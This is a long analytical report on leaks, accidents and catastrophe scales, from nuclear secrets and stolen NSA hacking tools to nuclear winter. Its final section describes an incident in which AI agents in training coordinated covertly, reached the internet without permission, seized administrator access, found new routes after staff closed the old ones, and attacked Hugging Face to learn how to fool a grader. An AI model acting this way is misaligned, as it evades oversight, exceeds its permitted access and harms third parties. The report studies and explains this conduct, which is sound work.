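Nuclear weapon designs are easier to obtain than governments once hoped. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which an American weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s. Three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons tried to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, and the experiment did not require them to build it.

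Later builders were also slower than the United States, even with help. The United States tested a bomb a little over two years after Los Alamos opened. The Soviet Union, which had a description of that bomb, took four years from the start of its crash program. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, took more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build one.

This comparison is limited because nobody has separated the effect of missing skill from the effect of missing material. The Soviet delay came largely from a shortage of uranium and a production reactor that stood idle for a year, and both are partly problems of supply. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal, lists money, processing plants and enriched uranium or plutonium, as well as specialists, among the things a new nuclear state needs. Lack of skill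 and lack of material both protected the world from Khan's customers for a time, and neither depended on anyone keeping a secret.

### The anthrax letters

The need for tacit skill does not stop a person who already has it. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two American senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

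The anthrax spores belonged to a laboratory strain, so the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looked for a scientist. It spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom the government later paid $5.8 million in a settlement. It then concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

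Part of the case against Ivins was a genetic match between the spores in the letters and a flask in his care. The National Academies reviewed the science at the FBI's request. According to Good Morning America, the reviewers found that the spores were consistent with the flask, but that somebody must have grown them further and that the data did not rule out other sources. The science alone could not prove who sent the letters. The reviewers did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so their doubts don't clear him.

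An insider is the most likely explanation. If the FBI was wrong, someone else with access to a laboratory strain and the skill to grow it did this and has never been caught.

### The NSA's lost tool

A thief needs far less skill to use stolen software, because a finished program carries out its task for whoever runs it. The best-documented example began at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications.

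The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows operating system and wrote a tool, known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. Telling Microsoft about the flaw would have protected every Windows user, but the agency kept it secret for more than five years so that it could go on spying, according to former officials who spoke to *The Washington Post* in 2017. They described the intelligence it gathered as exceptionally valuable, though some of them had also worried about what would happen if the tool got loose.

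In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools on the internet. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking secret files home for about 20 years, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the group. Some NSA tools may have leaked even earlier. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers were using versions of them by March 2016, and suggested that the hackers had captured them when the NSA used them in an attack.

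The agency finally warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. The patch protected anyone who had installed it, but a great many organizations had not. Some feared that an update would break old equipment, and others had just put it off.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a self-spreading program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Victims included the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, the carmaker Renault, the German railways and Russia's interior ministry. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, estimated that the trusts canceled about 19,000 appointments. The health service's technology agency had told the trusts to install the patch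 in March and April. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

WannaCry could have spread much further. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, registered a web address that appeared in its code, hoping to track the worm, and found that doing so had stopped it from spreading.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and spread it first through an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like another ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It combined leaked NSA exploits with other methods of spreading, so a single unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, and then foreign companies that did business there. Merck, the American drug company, lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million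 and the Danish shipping line Maersk up to $300 million.

Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company recovered a crucial part of its network only because a power cut had taken its Ghana office offline before the attack.

Estimates of the damage from WannaCry range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more. The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. NotPetya also struck Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, which suggests that its creators lost control of it too.

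The NSA's defenders can correctly say that spying requires secret flaws, that Microsoft had a patch ready in time, and that the victims should have installed it. But this defense relies on thousands of organizations promptly doing what they often do late. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it, they would have had years to install a patch. Because they all ran the same software, one flaw caused a common-cause failure across much of the world. Still, companies restored their systems within weeks or months. The damage from NotPetya, $10 billion, falls near the bottom of the "bounded" grade on Stix and colleagues' scale.

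### The CIA's review of its own leak

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents about the hacking tools of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). A CIA employee had taken the files about a year earlier, and the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published them.

The CIA's task force issued its report in October of that year, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in 2020. The task force found that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, the largest data loss in the agency's history. The unit responsible had prioritized building weapons over protecting them, and its everyday security was "woefully lax". Staff shared administrators' passwords, and most of the tools were open to people who didn't need them.

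This resembles the production pressure at NASA, but the failure was harder to detect. Engineers could see the erosion on a returned O-ring, whereas secretly copying a file leaves nothing to inspect. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". In 2024 a court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes.

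### Secrets that held

A list of famous leaks is a biased sample. It omits secrets that were kept, which makes leaks seem more common than they are, and thefts that were never detected, which makes them seem rarer.

Governments have kept some large secrets for as long as they needed to. About 10,000 people worked at or for Bletchley Park, where Britain read German military codes, and Germany kept using the codes until it surrendered. The public learned of the work only in the 1970s. The atomic bomb also seems to have surprised Germany's physicists. British officers secretly recorded Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues hearing the news of Hiroshima, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weaker evidence that the secret was kept, since its government might have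 heard something and disbelieved it.

Britain kept its 1941 report on the atomic bomb and its codebreaking secret from Germany, its main concern, but not from the Soviet Union, its ally. John Cairncross, a British official, probably leaked the bomb report to the Soviets. He later worked at Bletchley Park and passed them decoded German messages.

Keeping a secret sometimes makes little difference. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union found the principle of the modern hydrogen bomb without stealing it. In a 1955 letter to Soviet leaders, the project's chiefs wrote that they didn't know whether the Americans had the same idea. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on this principle three years after the United States did.

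The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret in any year. The chance that N people keep it for T years is

0.9999^(N × T).

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is about 37% when 1,000 people know it and about 95% when 50 do. The figures are invented, and people don't leak independently, but the example shows why restricting access is usually the cheapest protection.

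### Leaks of AI models

In AI, the equivalent of a stolen blueprint would be a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

AI model weights have already leaked, though the models were weak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, with little effect, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. No major harm is known to have followed. That July Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

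*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, examined how to protect more dangerous models. It identified 38 kinds of attack and sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for dishonest insiders. It judged that companies could not yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable states and would need government help to do so.

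The public record since then includes many thefts, but no confirmed case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and took billing information, datasets and other AI-related data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

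Unauthorized use is much more common. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam and accused them of using stolen customer logins to reach its AI services and reselling the access. By late 2026 selling stolen access was an established trade. Greig cites Google investigators who found that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

The most sensitive case involved Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release and had restricted because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum got access to it on the day in April 2026 that the company announced a limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group kept using the model, though reportedly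 not for hacking.

In June the American government ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off. One reason for the order was a suspicion that a group linked to China had got into Mythos, according to a single unnamed source cited in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). The suspicion remains unconfirmed.

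A company can switch off a model only while it holds the sole copy, so Meta could not switch off LLaMA after it leaked. If an intruder gains access to a model without copying it, the company can cut off that access but cannot undo what the intruder has already done with the model. Using a model's answers to train another model comes closer to copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with millions of Claude's answers, collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Closing the accounts would not remove what the companies' models had learned.

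### Whether missing skill would stop a thief

The limit that held back Libya mostly doesn't apply to model weights. Someone who buys a centrifuge design must still find the metal and learn to build the machine, whereas a file of weights is the finished product of training. A thief needs only competent engineers and enough computers to run the model, and ordinary companies run large models every day.

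Computing hardware is the main remaining limit. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. That rules out one motive for theft, but a spy agency or criminal group would need far fewer chips to run the model for its own attacks, and could rent them. Hardware still limits how many copies a thief can run at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of agents working together.

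Much of the ability to build the next model lies in the tacit knowledge of the researchers who trained the last one, including their habits and judgment, and a thief doesn't get this with the weights. A stolen model also becomes less of an advantage as its developer builds better ones and openly released models catch up. But a thief who wants to attack a hospital now doesn't need a newer model, and a capable enough model might help an unskilled user with some of the practical work that Khan's customers found hard.

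## How large a disaster can grow with no intelligent opponent

Germs have escaped from laboratories, hydrogen bombs have fallen out of aircraft, and stolen hacking tools have shut down hospitals. Humanity has recovered each time, but people who think ordinary failure is enough for a catastrophe expect that one day it will not. Others think a disaster with no intelligence directing it will end on its own or give people time to stop it. This section starts with what ended the largest disasters so far, because the same thing may not end a larger one.

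### The worst so far

| Disaster | Toll | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Banqiao dam, China, 1975 | 26,000 to 240,000 deaths | The reservoirs emptied and the flood spread out |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | 2,300 to 25,000 deaths | The tank ran out, and the gas thinned with distance |
| Chernobyl reactor, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 deaths within months, and perhaps 4,000 to 60,000 eventually | The fire burned out, and workers evacuated the area and enclosed the reactor |
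| Influenza, worldwide, 1977 | About 700,000 deaths | Older people were immune, and younger people became so |
| NotPetya, worldwide, 2017 | $10 billion | Companies rebuilt their networks |

The ranges are wide mainly because people count different things. When a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of smaller ones, about 26,000 people drowned. The higher figures add those who died of disease and hunger afterward. At Bhopal, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant and about 40 tons of poisonous gas drifted over the city at night. The low figure is an early official count, and the high one includes people who died over the following years. Most of Chernobyl's estimated deaths are cancers that nobody can tell apart from ordinary ones, so the total depends on how much harm researchers attribute to small doses of radiation.

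The figure of 700,000 influenza deaths is also doubtful. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000, which would imply only about 210,000 deaths among the 4.2 billion people then alive. Even 700,000 deaths would have been one person in 6,000.

Banqiao, Bhopal and Chernobyl each released a limited store of something harmful, and the harm faded as that store ran out or dispersed. The virus and the computer worm copied themselves as they spread, so distance hardly slowed them. They did little damage relative to how far they spread because the virus was mild and the worm destroyed data rather than killing people.

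### What lets a failure grow

For anything that copies itself, the crucial number is how many new cases each case causes, which epidemiologists call R. If R is 0.9, an outbreak dies out after an average of

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 cases.

If R is 2 and nothing slows the spread, the 33rd round of infection alone would amount to about 8.6 billion cases (2^33), more than the world's population. A modest change in a germ, or in how people behave, can therefore determine whether an outbreak remains a little-known cluster or becomes a pandemic. The 2004 quarantine in Beijing worked by pushing R below 1.

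A failure can also reach millions of systems without spreading from one to another, if they all share a component. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for its security software. The program supplied 20 inputs, but the update called for a 21st, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to fix them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and one insurer estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

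Those computers made up less than 1% of the world's Windows machines. Their failure did so much damage because airlines, hospitals and banks had chosen the same product, partly for safety. Recovery was fairly quick because the data survived and the technicians' own tools still worked. A fault that wiped disks or disabled the systems people needed for repairs would have been much harder to reverse.

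When systems depend closely on one another, a failure in one can spread to others of a different kind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that governments and companies have built food, water, energy, trade and finance systems for efficiency rather than resilience. Even a "limited" nuclear exchange could therefore sharply raise food prices and shut off water and power far from any explosion.

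Retaliation differs from these because people decide to take the next step. One missile launched by mistake would be a terrible but local disaster, unless the country it hit fired back. A nuclear war does have intelligent opponents, but they would be trying to defeat each other, not to hunt down survivors in places like New Zealand.

### Accidental nuclear war

A nuclear war started by mistake is the clearest case of a possible global catastrophe without AI. The weapons exist, false alarms have happened, and nuclear-armed countries have plans for firing back. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of a mistaken launch at 0.02% to 7%.

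The explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but hunger might kill far more. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. It could stay there for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in the 1980s.

In 2022 a team led by Rutgers University researchers estimated the resulting famine by feeding a climate model's output into models of crops and fisheries. In their smallest war, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people directly and put 5 million metric tons of soot into the stratosphere, and 255 million more people have no food by the end of the second year. If the two countries used 500 larger weapons, about 2.5 billion people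 would have no food. In a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400 weapons, the explosions kill 360 million people, world crop production falls by about 90%, and more than 5 billion people could starve.

The estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or grow emergency foods such as seaweed. In the same models, even the war with 500 weapons would leave enough food for everybody if people wasted none, ate the grain they now feed to animals and shared everything evenly across the world. That much cooperation is unlikely, but the death toll would depend on political decisions as well as the amount of soot.

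Other scientists doubt that the soot would get high enough. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest war. Their fires produced 3.7 million metric tons of soot, not far below the usual figure, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather soon removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million metric tons of soot at the top of the weather layer, they got about the same cooling as earlier studies. The two sides largely agree about how soot at that height would affect the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

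The scientists whose work Reisner's Los Alamos team criticized objected that the team had simulated a fire in a suburb instead of a dense city, stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, and left out the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses, which helps lift smoke. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by a third group, covered both suburbs and dense cities, using a model of individual smoke plumes together with a model of the global climate. According to ZME Science, the results showed that suburban fires would have little or no effect on climate, but fires in dense cities could cool the planet three times as much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. The amount of cooling therefore depends a good deal on what the weapons hit and how much there is to burn.

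At Congress's request, the National Academies reviewed the evidence independently in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review did no new modeling, but found uncertainty that accumulates at every step from the explosion to the harvest. The uncertainty is greatest about how cities would burn and how people would respond. The review also criticized earlier studies for assuming wars that were too large. Many assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that countries would fire everything they owned, when about half is more likely. The review's own scenario for a large war uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number used in the estimate of 5 billion deaths.

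Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly played it down, and suspects that their employers' interests explain the difference. That may be partly true, but the 2020 study from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that burning cities would cause marked cooling. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

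Such a war would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, depending on which side is right about soot. Either toll would be a global catastrophe, so catastrophic loss of control doesn't require superintelligence. It is much less clear that a nuclear war would end humanity. Even in the worst case from 2022, harvests could still feed about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation, and Australia's wheat harvest would shrink little.

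### The scale of an engineered pandemic

An engineered pathogen might kill a larger share of humanity than the bombs would, because it would spread on its own. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures for an escaped influenza virus reached 1.6 billion deaths, and a pathogen designed to do harm might be worse.

Even so, epidemics usually end before they reach everybody, because the germ runs out of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, everyone mixes evenly, nobody is immune at the start, and nobody catches the disease twice. The share of people who ever catch it, z, satisfies

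z = 1 − e^(−R × z).

If R is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease. If R is 5, about 99.3% do, which leaves roughly 57 million people uninfected out of 8.2 billion. If such a disease killed everyone who caught it, it would be the worst event in human history, but it would not end the species.

Real people don't mix evenly. They hide, close borders and live on remote islands, so more of them would probably escape infection than the model predicts. But survivors might starve if too few people remained to run farms and power stations. Someone could also release a second germ to reach those who had escaped the first, but whoever did so, human or otherwise, would be an intelligent opponent.

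### Why the record is a poor ceiling

Losses from disasters are often heavy-tailed, which means that a few huge events can outweigh all the rest. Human height, by contrast, is thin-tailed. The tallest person on record stood 2.72 meters, and nobody will ever be ten times as tall, so the largest height seen so far is a good guide to the largest possible.

Suppose the chance that a disaster kills at least x people is proportional to 1/x, and that 100 disasters have each killed at least 1,000. About ten of them will have killed at least 10,000 people, and about one will have killed at least 100,000. The record may contain nothing close to a million deaths. Yet the chance that at least one of the next 100 disasters kills a million or more is

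1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10%. And whenever a disaster does break the record, there is a one in ten chance that it is at least ten times as bad as the old one.

Averages mislead in the same way. Under this rule, disasters that kill 1 million to 10 million people contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill 1,000 to 10,000, but an average of the first 100 events would probably include none of the larger ones.

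The 1889 dam failure at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, killed about 2,200 people and was among the worst on record. The Banqiao dam failure later killed at least ten times as many.

But the curve can't continue forever, because a dam failure can't drown more people than live downstream, and a gas cloud thins as it travels. Pooling dams, reactors and viruses in one curve hides these limits, and only things that replicate or provoke retaliation have much chance of killing billions. A heavy tail is a good reason to think a disaster could kill more than 700,000 people, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because killing the last scattered survivors may be a different problem from killing the next million people in a city.

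### No one survives to record an extinction

Another reason to distrust the record is that if a disaster had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It is an observation selection effect, which arises because evidence reaches only those in a position to observe it.

Ćirković had already set out a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a planet suffers some great disaster, and Q the chance that its inhabitants, or their ancestors, come through it. Imagine 1,000 planets with P = 50% and Q = 10%. The disaster strikes 500 of them, and life that can later study the past survives on 50 of those. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of the 550, or 9%, find such a disaster in their history. If they took that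 as the risk, they would be too optimistic by a factor of

(1 − P + P × Q) / Q = (1 − 0.5 + 0.05) / 0.1 = 5.5.

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. A record of the past contains no examples of disasters that nobody survives, however common such disasters are.

Researchers can sometimes get around the bias. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered cosmic events that would destroy a whole planet. If these were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, since later ones would be less likely to last until observers evolved. Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such events happen less than once in a billion years. But this method works only for dangers unrelated to human activity, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or laboratories.

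One objection is that survival is evidence after all. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces 50 marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, suppose two theories seem equally likely, one giving a 50% chance of extinction per century and the other 1%. After two centuries, humanity would still exist with a probability of 25% under the first theory and 98% under the second. Ordinary probability then gives the safer theory a chance of

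0.98 / (0.98 + 0.25) ≈ 80%.

Defenders of the shadow answer that survivors would see a clean record under either theory, so the record isn't evidence for one over the other. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right. The prisoner's reasoning seems more natural, but it gives limited comfort here because the most dangerous technologies are too new for their clean record to prove much.

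The effect also hardly changes the evidence about recoverable catastrophes, because those leave witnesses. Some evidence, such as the record of impacts in the Moon's craters, doesn't depend on human survival at all. The effect makes a clean record less reassuring about extinction, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

### From catastrophe to extinction

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 75% of known species, so a mass extinction doesn't require an intelligent opponent. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an outline of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, nuclear war would cause physical changes similar to those after the impact but less extreme. Toon thinks these changes and social breakdown could together kill nearly everyone on Earth. That death toll would be well above the 2022 famine estimates, which he helped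 produce.

A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* also concluded that famine after a nuclear war and the malicious use of AI both carry a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). This is a weak claim, since almost nothing that is physically possible has a probability of exactly zero. The commission had no past human extinctions to study, so it relied on experts and on a 2022 tournament of forecasters with unusually good records.

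That tournament also asked about catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The typical forecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of extinction from nuclear weapons at about 0.07%. For AI, the figures were about 2% and 0.4%. Extinction was therefore roughly one fiftieth as likely as catastrophe for nuclear weapons, and about a fifth as likely for AI. The forecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, but that one caused by AI was more likely to end in extinction, much as the second view holds. These figures are only opinions, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2022.

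*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyzes how AI might contribute to three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and the lasting loss of human influence over the future. In the paper's illustrative sequence, a dangerous process has to cause real harm, spread widely and outlast attempts to stop it before it becomes a catastrophe. An argument that the catastrophe would lead to one of the permanent outcomes would also have to show that preservation and recovery fail.

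Each of these steps needs its own evidence. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed global institutions would need some further way to kill everyone. For a permanent collapse, somebody must explain why the survivors could never rebuild. It isn't enough that they haven't rebuilt by some date. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk that passes through a catastrophe as

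P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q now stands for the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after the catastrophe. They give no estimates, but it is easy to see how much Q matters. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and humanity would avoid a permanent outcome 99 times out of 100, the existential risk by this route is 0.1%. If it would do so only half the time, the risk is 5%. A slow loss of influence with no catastrophe along the way would add to either figure.

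They also reject the claim that superintelligence is required. A system with narrow skills could do great harm if enough institutions relied on it or if many copies shared the same flaw. But they add that this doesn't prove a moderately capable system could cause a permanent disaster. Someone would still have to give a credible account of how the disaster would get past the remaining safeguards and keep survivors from recovering.

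This analysis is about AI, but most of it applies equally to nuclear war and pandemics. Ordinary failure could credibly lead to catastrophe, but there is little evidence that it could go on to cause extinction. An intelligent opponent might pursue the survivors, whereas a disaster without one would leave them only its effects to contend with.

### What would change minds

If realistic simulations of burning cities, checked against large real fires, showed that rain removes most of the soot, the case that a nuclear war would kill billions would be considerably weaker. If they showed soot reaching the stratosphere even after a modest nuclear war, more of the recorded false alarms would look like events that could have led to a global catastrophe.

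If trials showed that communities could feed themselves through years of cold and dim light without imported fuel, fertilizer or seed, there would be less reason to fear that ordinary human failure could cause extinction. Such trials would provide better evidence about extinction than another estimate of the death toll, because they would test whether the survivors could stay alive.

A sound counterexample would be reason to abandon the view that only a superior intelligence could make the loss permanent. One might be a germ that spread unnoticed for months, killed nearly everyone and persisted in animals, so that people who came out of hiding caught it too. Another might be good evidence that an industrial society couldn't be rebuilt, perhaps because people have already used up the most accessible coal and ores.

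More leaks and near misses of the size we have already seen should change few minds on this point, because both sides expect them. A disaster that kept spreading after its fuel should have run out, or after people had responded competently, would be much more informative.

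## Whether these failures carry over to AI

Past failures to control pathogens, nuclear weapons and secrets show how people behave and how accidents end. The evidence about people, such as staff who noticed a warning and carried on or officials who hid what had happened, should apply to AI companies, since they employ people too. The evidence about outcomes less clearly applies, because how an accident ends depends on what escaped. SARS stopped in Beijing because health workers could find the patients and isolate them, and the bombs that fell on Goldsboro stayed where they landed.

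### How AI differs

AI shares a trait with each of the older dangers. It can multiply, as germs do, and rivals want it, as they want weapons. A trained model is also a file, so it can leak, as secrets do.

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them with almost no effort. A state that wants a second warhead has to produce more plutonium or enriched uranium, but a company with enough computers can start 10,000 copies of a model as easily as one. All the copies have the same weaknesses, so whatever misleads one may well mislead the rest. Developers also can't recall a model after releasing its weights. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a common view that the models anyone can download are only three to six months behind OpenAI's best, and notes that users can sometimes remove the safeguards from these models.

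AI agents also act on their own. Unlike a virus, an agent that meets a barrier can look for another way past it, and a skilled one may find a fault that nobody knew about. Independent barriers protect well only if they fail by chance, which is no longer the case when an agent keeps testing them until one fails.

Unlike smallpox, AI is something people pay to bring into their hospitals. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) argues that control is most likely to erode through this kind of voluntary adoption, because people give an agent more tools and freedom each time it does a task well. It is also harder to decide on quarantine when that means switching off something that earns money.

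The need for large computers makes AI easier to control. A virus needs only a living host, but a leading model needs a lot of electricity and racks of expensive chips, which their owner can turn off. This safeguard weakens if downloadable models keep improving, or if agents learn to run copies of themselves on rented or hijacked computers.

### What happened at OpenAI

The best test so far of how these differences work in practice came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from the company's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report it published the same day.

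In May, OpenAI was training a research model that it did not intend to release. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible because they required files the agents couldn't reach. On 12 May, an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the shared notes and the unauthorized internet access.

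On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and found that the agents taking the test were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. On 5 July staff discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July.

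By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

Hugging Face found the break-in first. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, it went to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which by then had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20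 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day. It then locked away the model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' behavior. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board, but the investigators also found that over 90% of those active on it during the main attack quickly took part.

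The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got each one. They attacked in the hope that Hugging Face's files would show them how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Much like the Bhopal gas leak, the attack on Hugging Face ended largely by itself. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The agents inside OpenAI's own network carried on until staff stopped them a week later.

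The incident differed from any laboratory escape in that, after staff closed the agents' routes on 5 July, other agents found new ones within three days. These agents had gained some practice at this in training, because the research model had learned during the weeks when the first message board was running.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that OpenAI was careless. *The New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to a reprint in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This is the kind of production pressure that Barkett and colleagues describe. The leaders also did not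 know in July what a team had seen in May, which is a clear case of structural secrecy.

The company had also left training unattended in 2019, when a model trained overnight on a reward with its sign reversed. In 2026 it again failed to notice that training was rewarding the wrong things, but the models could now act on other people's computers.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who wants OpenAI's management replaced, argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that so-called rogue agents do what people program them to do. He compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for its dangerous fuel tank. But nobody at OpenAI programmed its agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortunato makes a better version of the argument, in which agents pursue the rewards that companies set and companies pursue the rewards that markets and governments set. Pursuing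 either kind of reward can lead to results people don't want.

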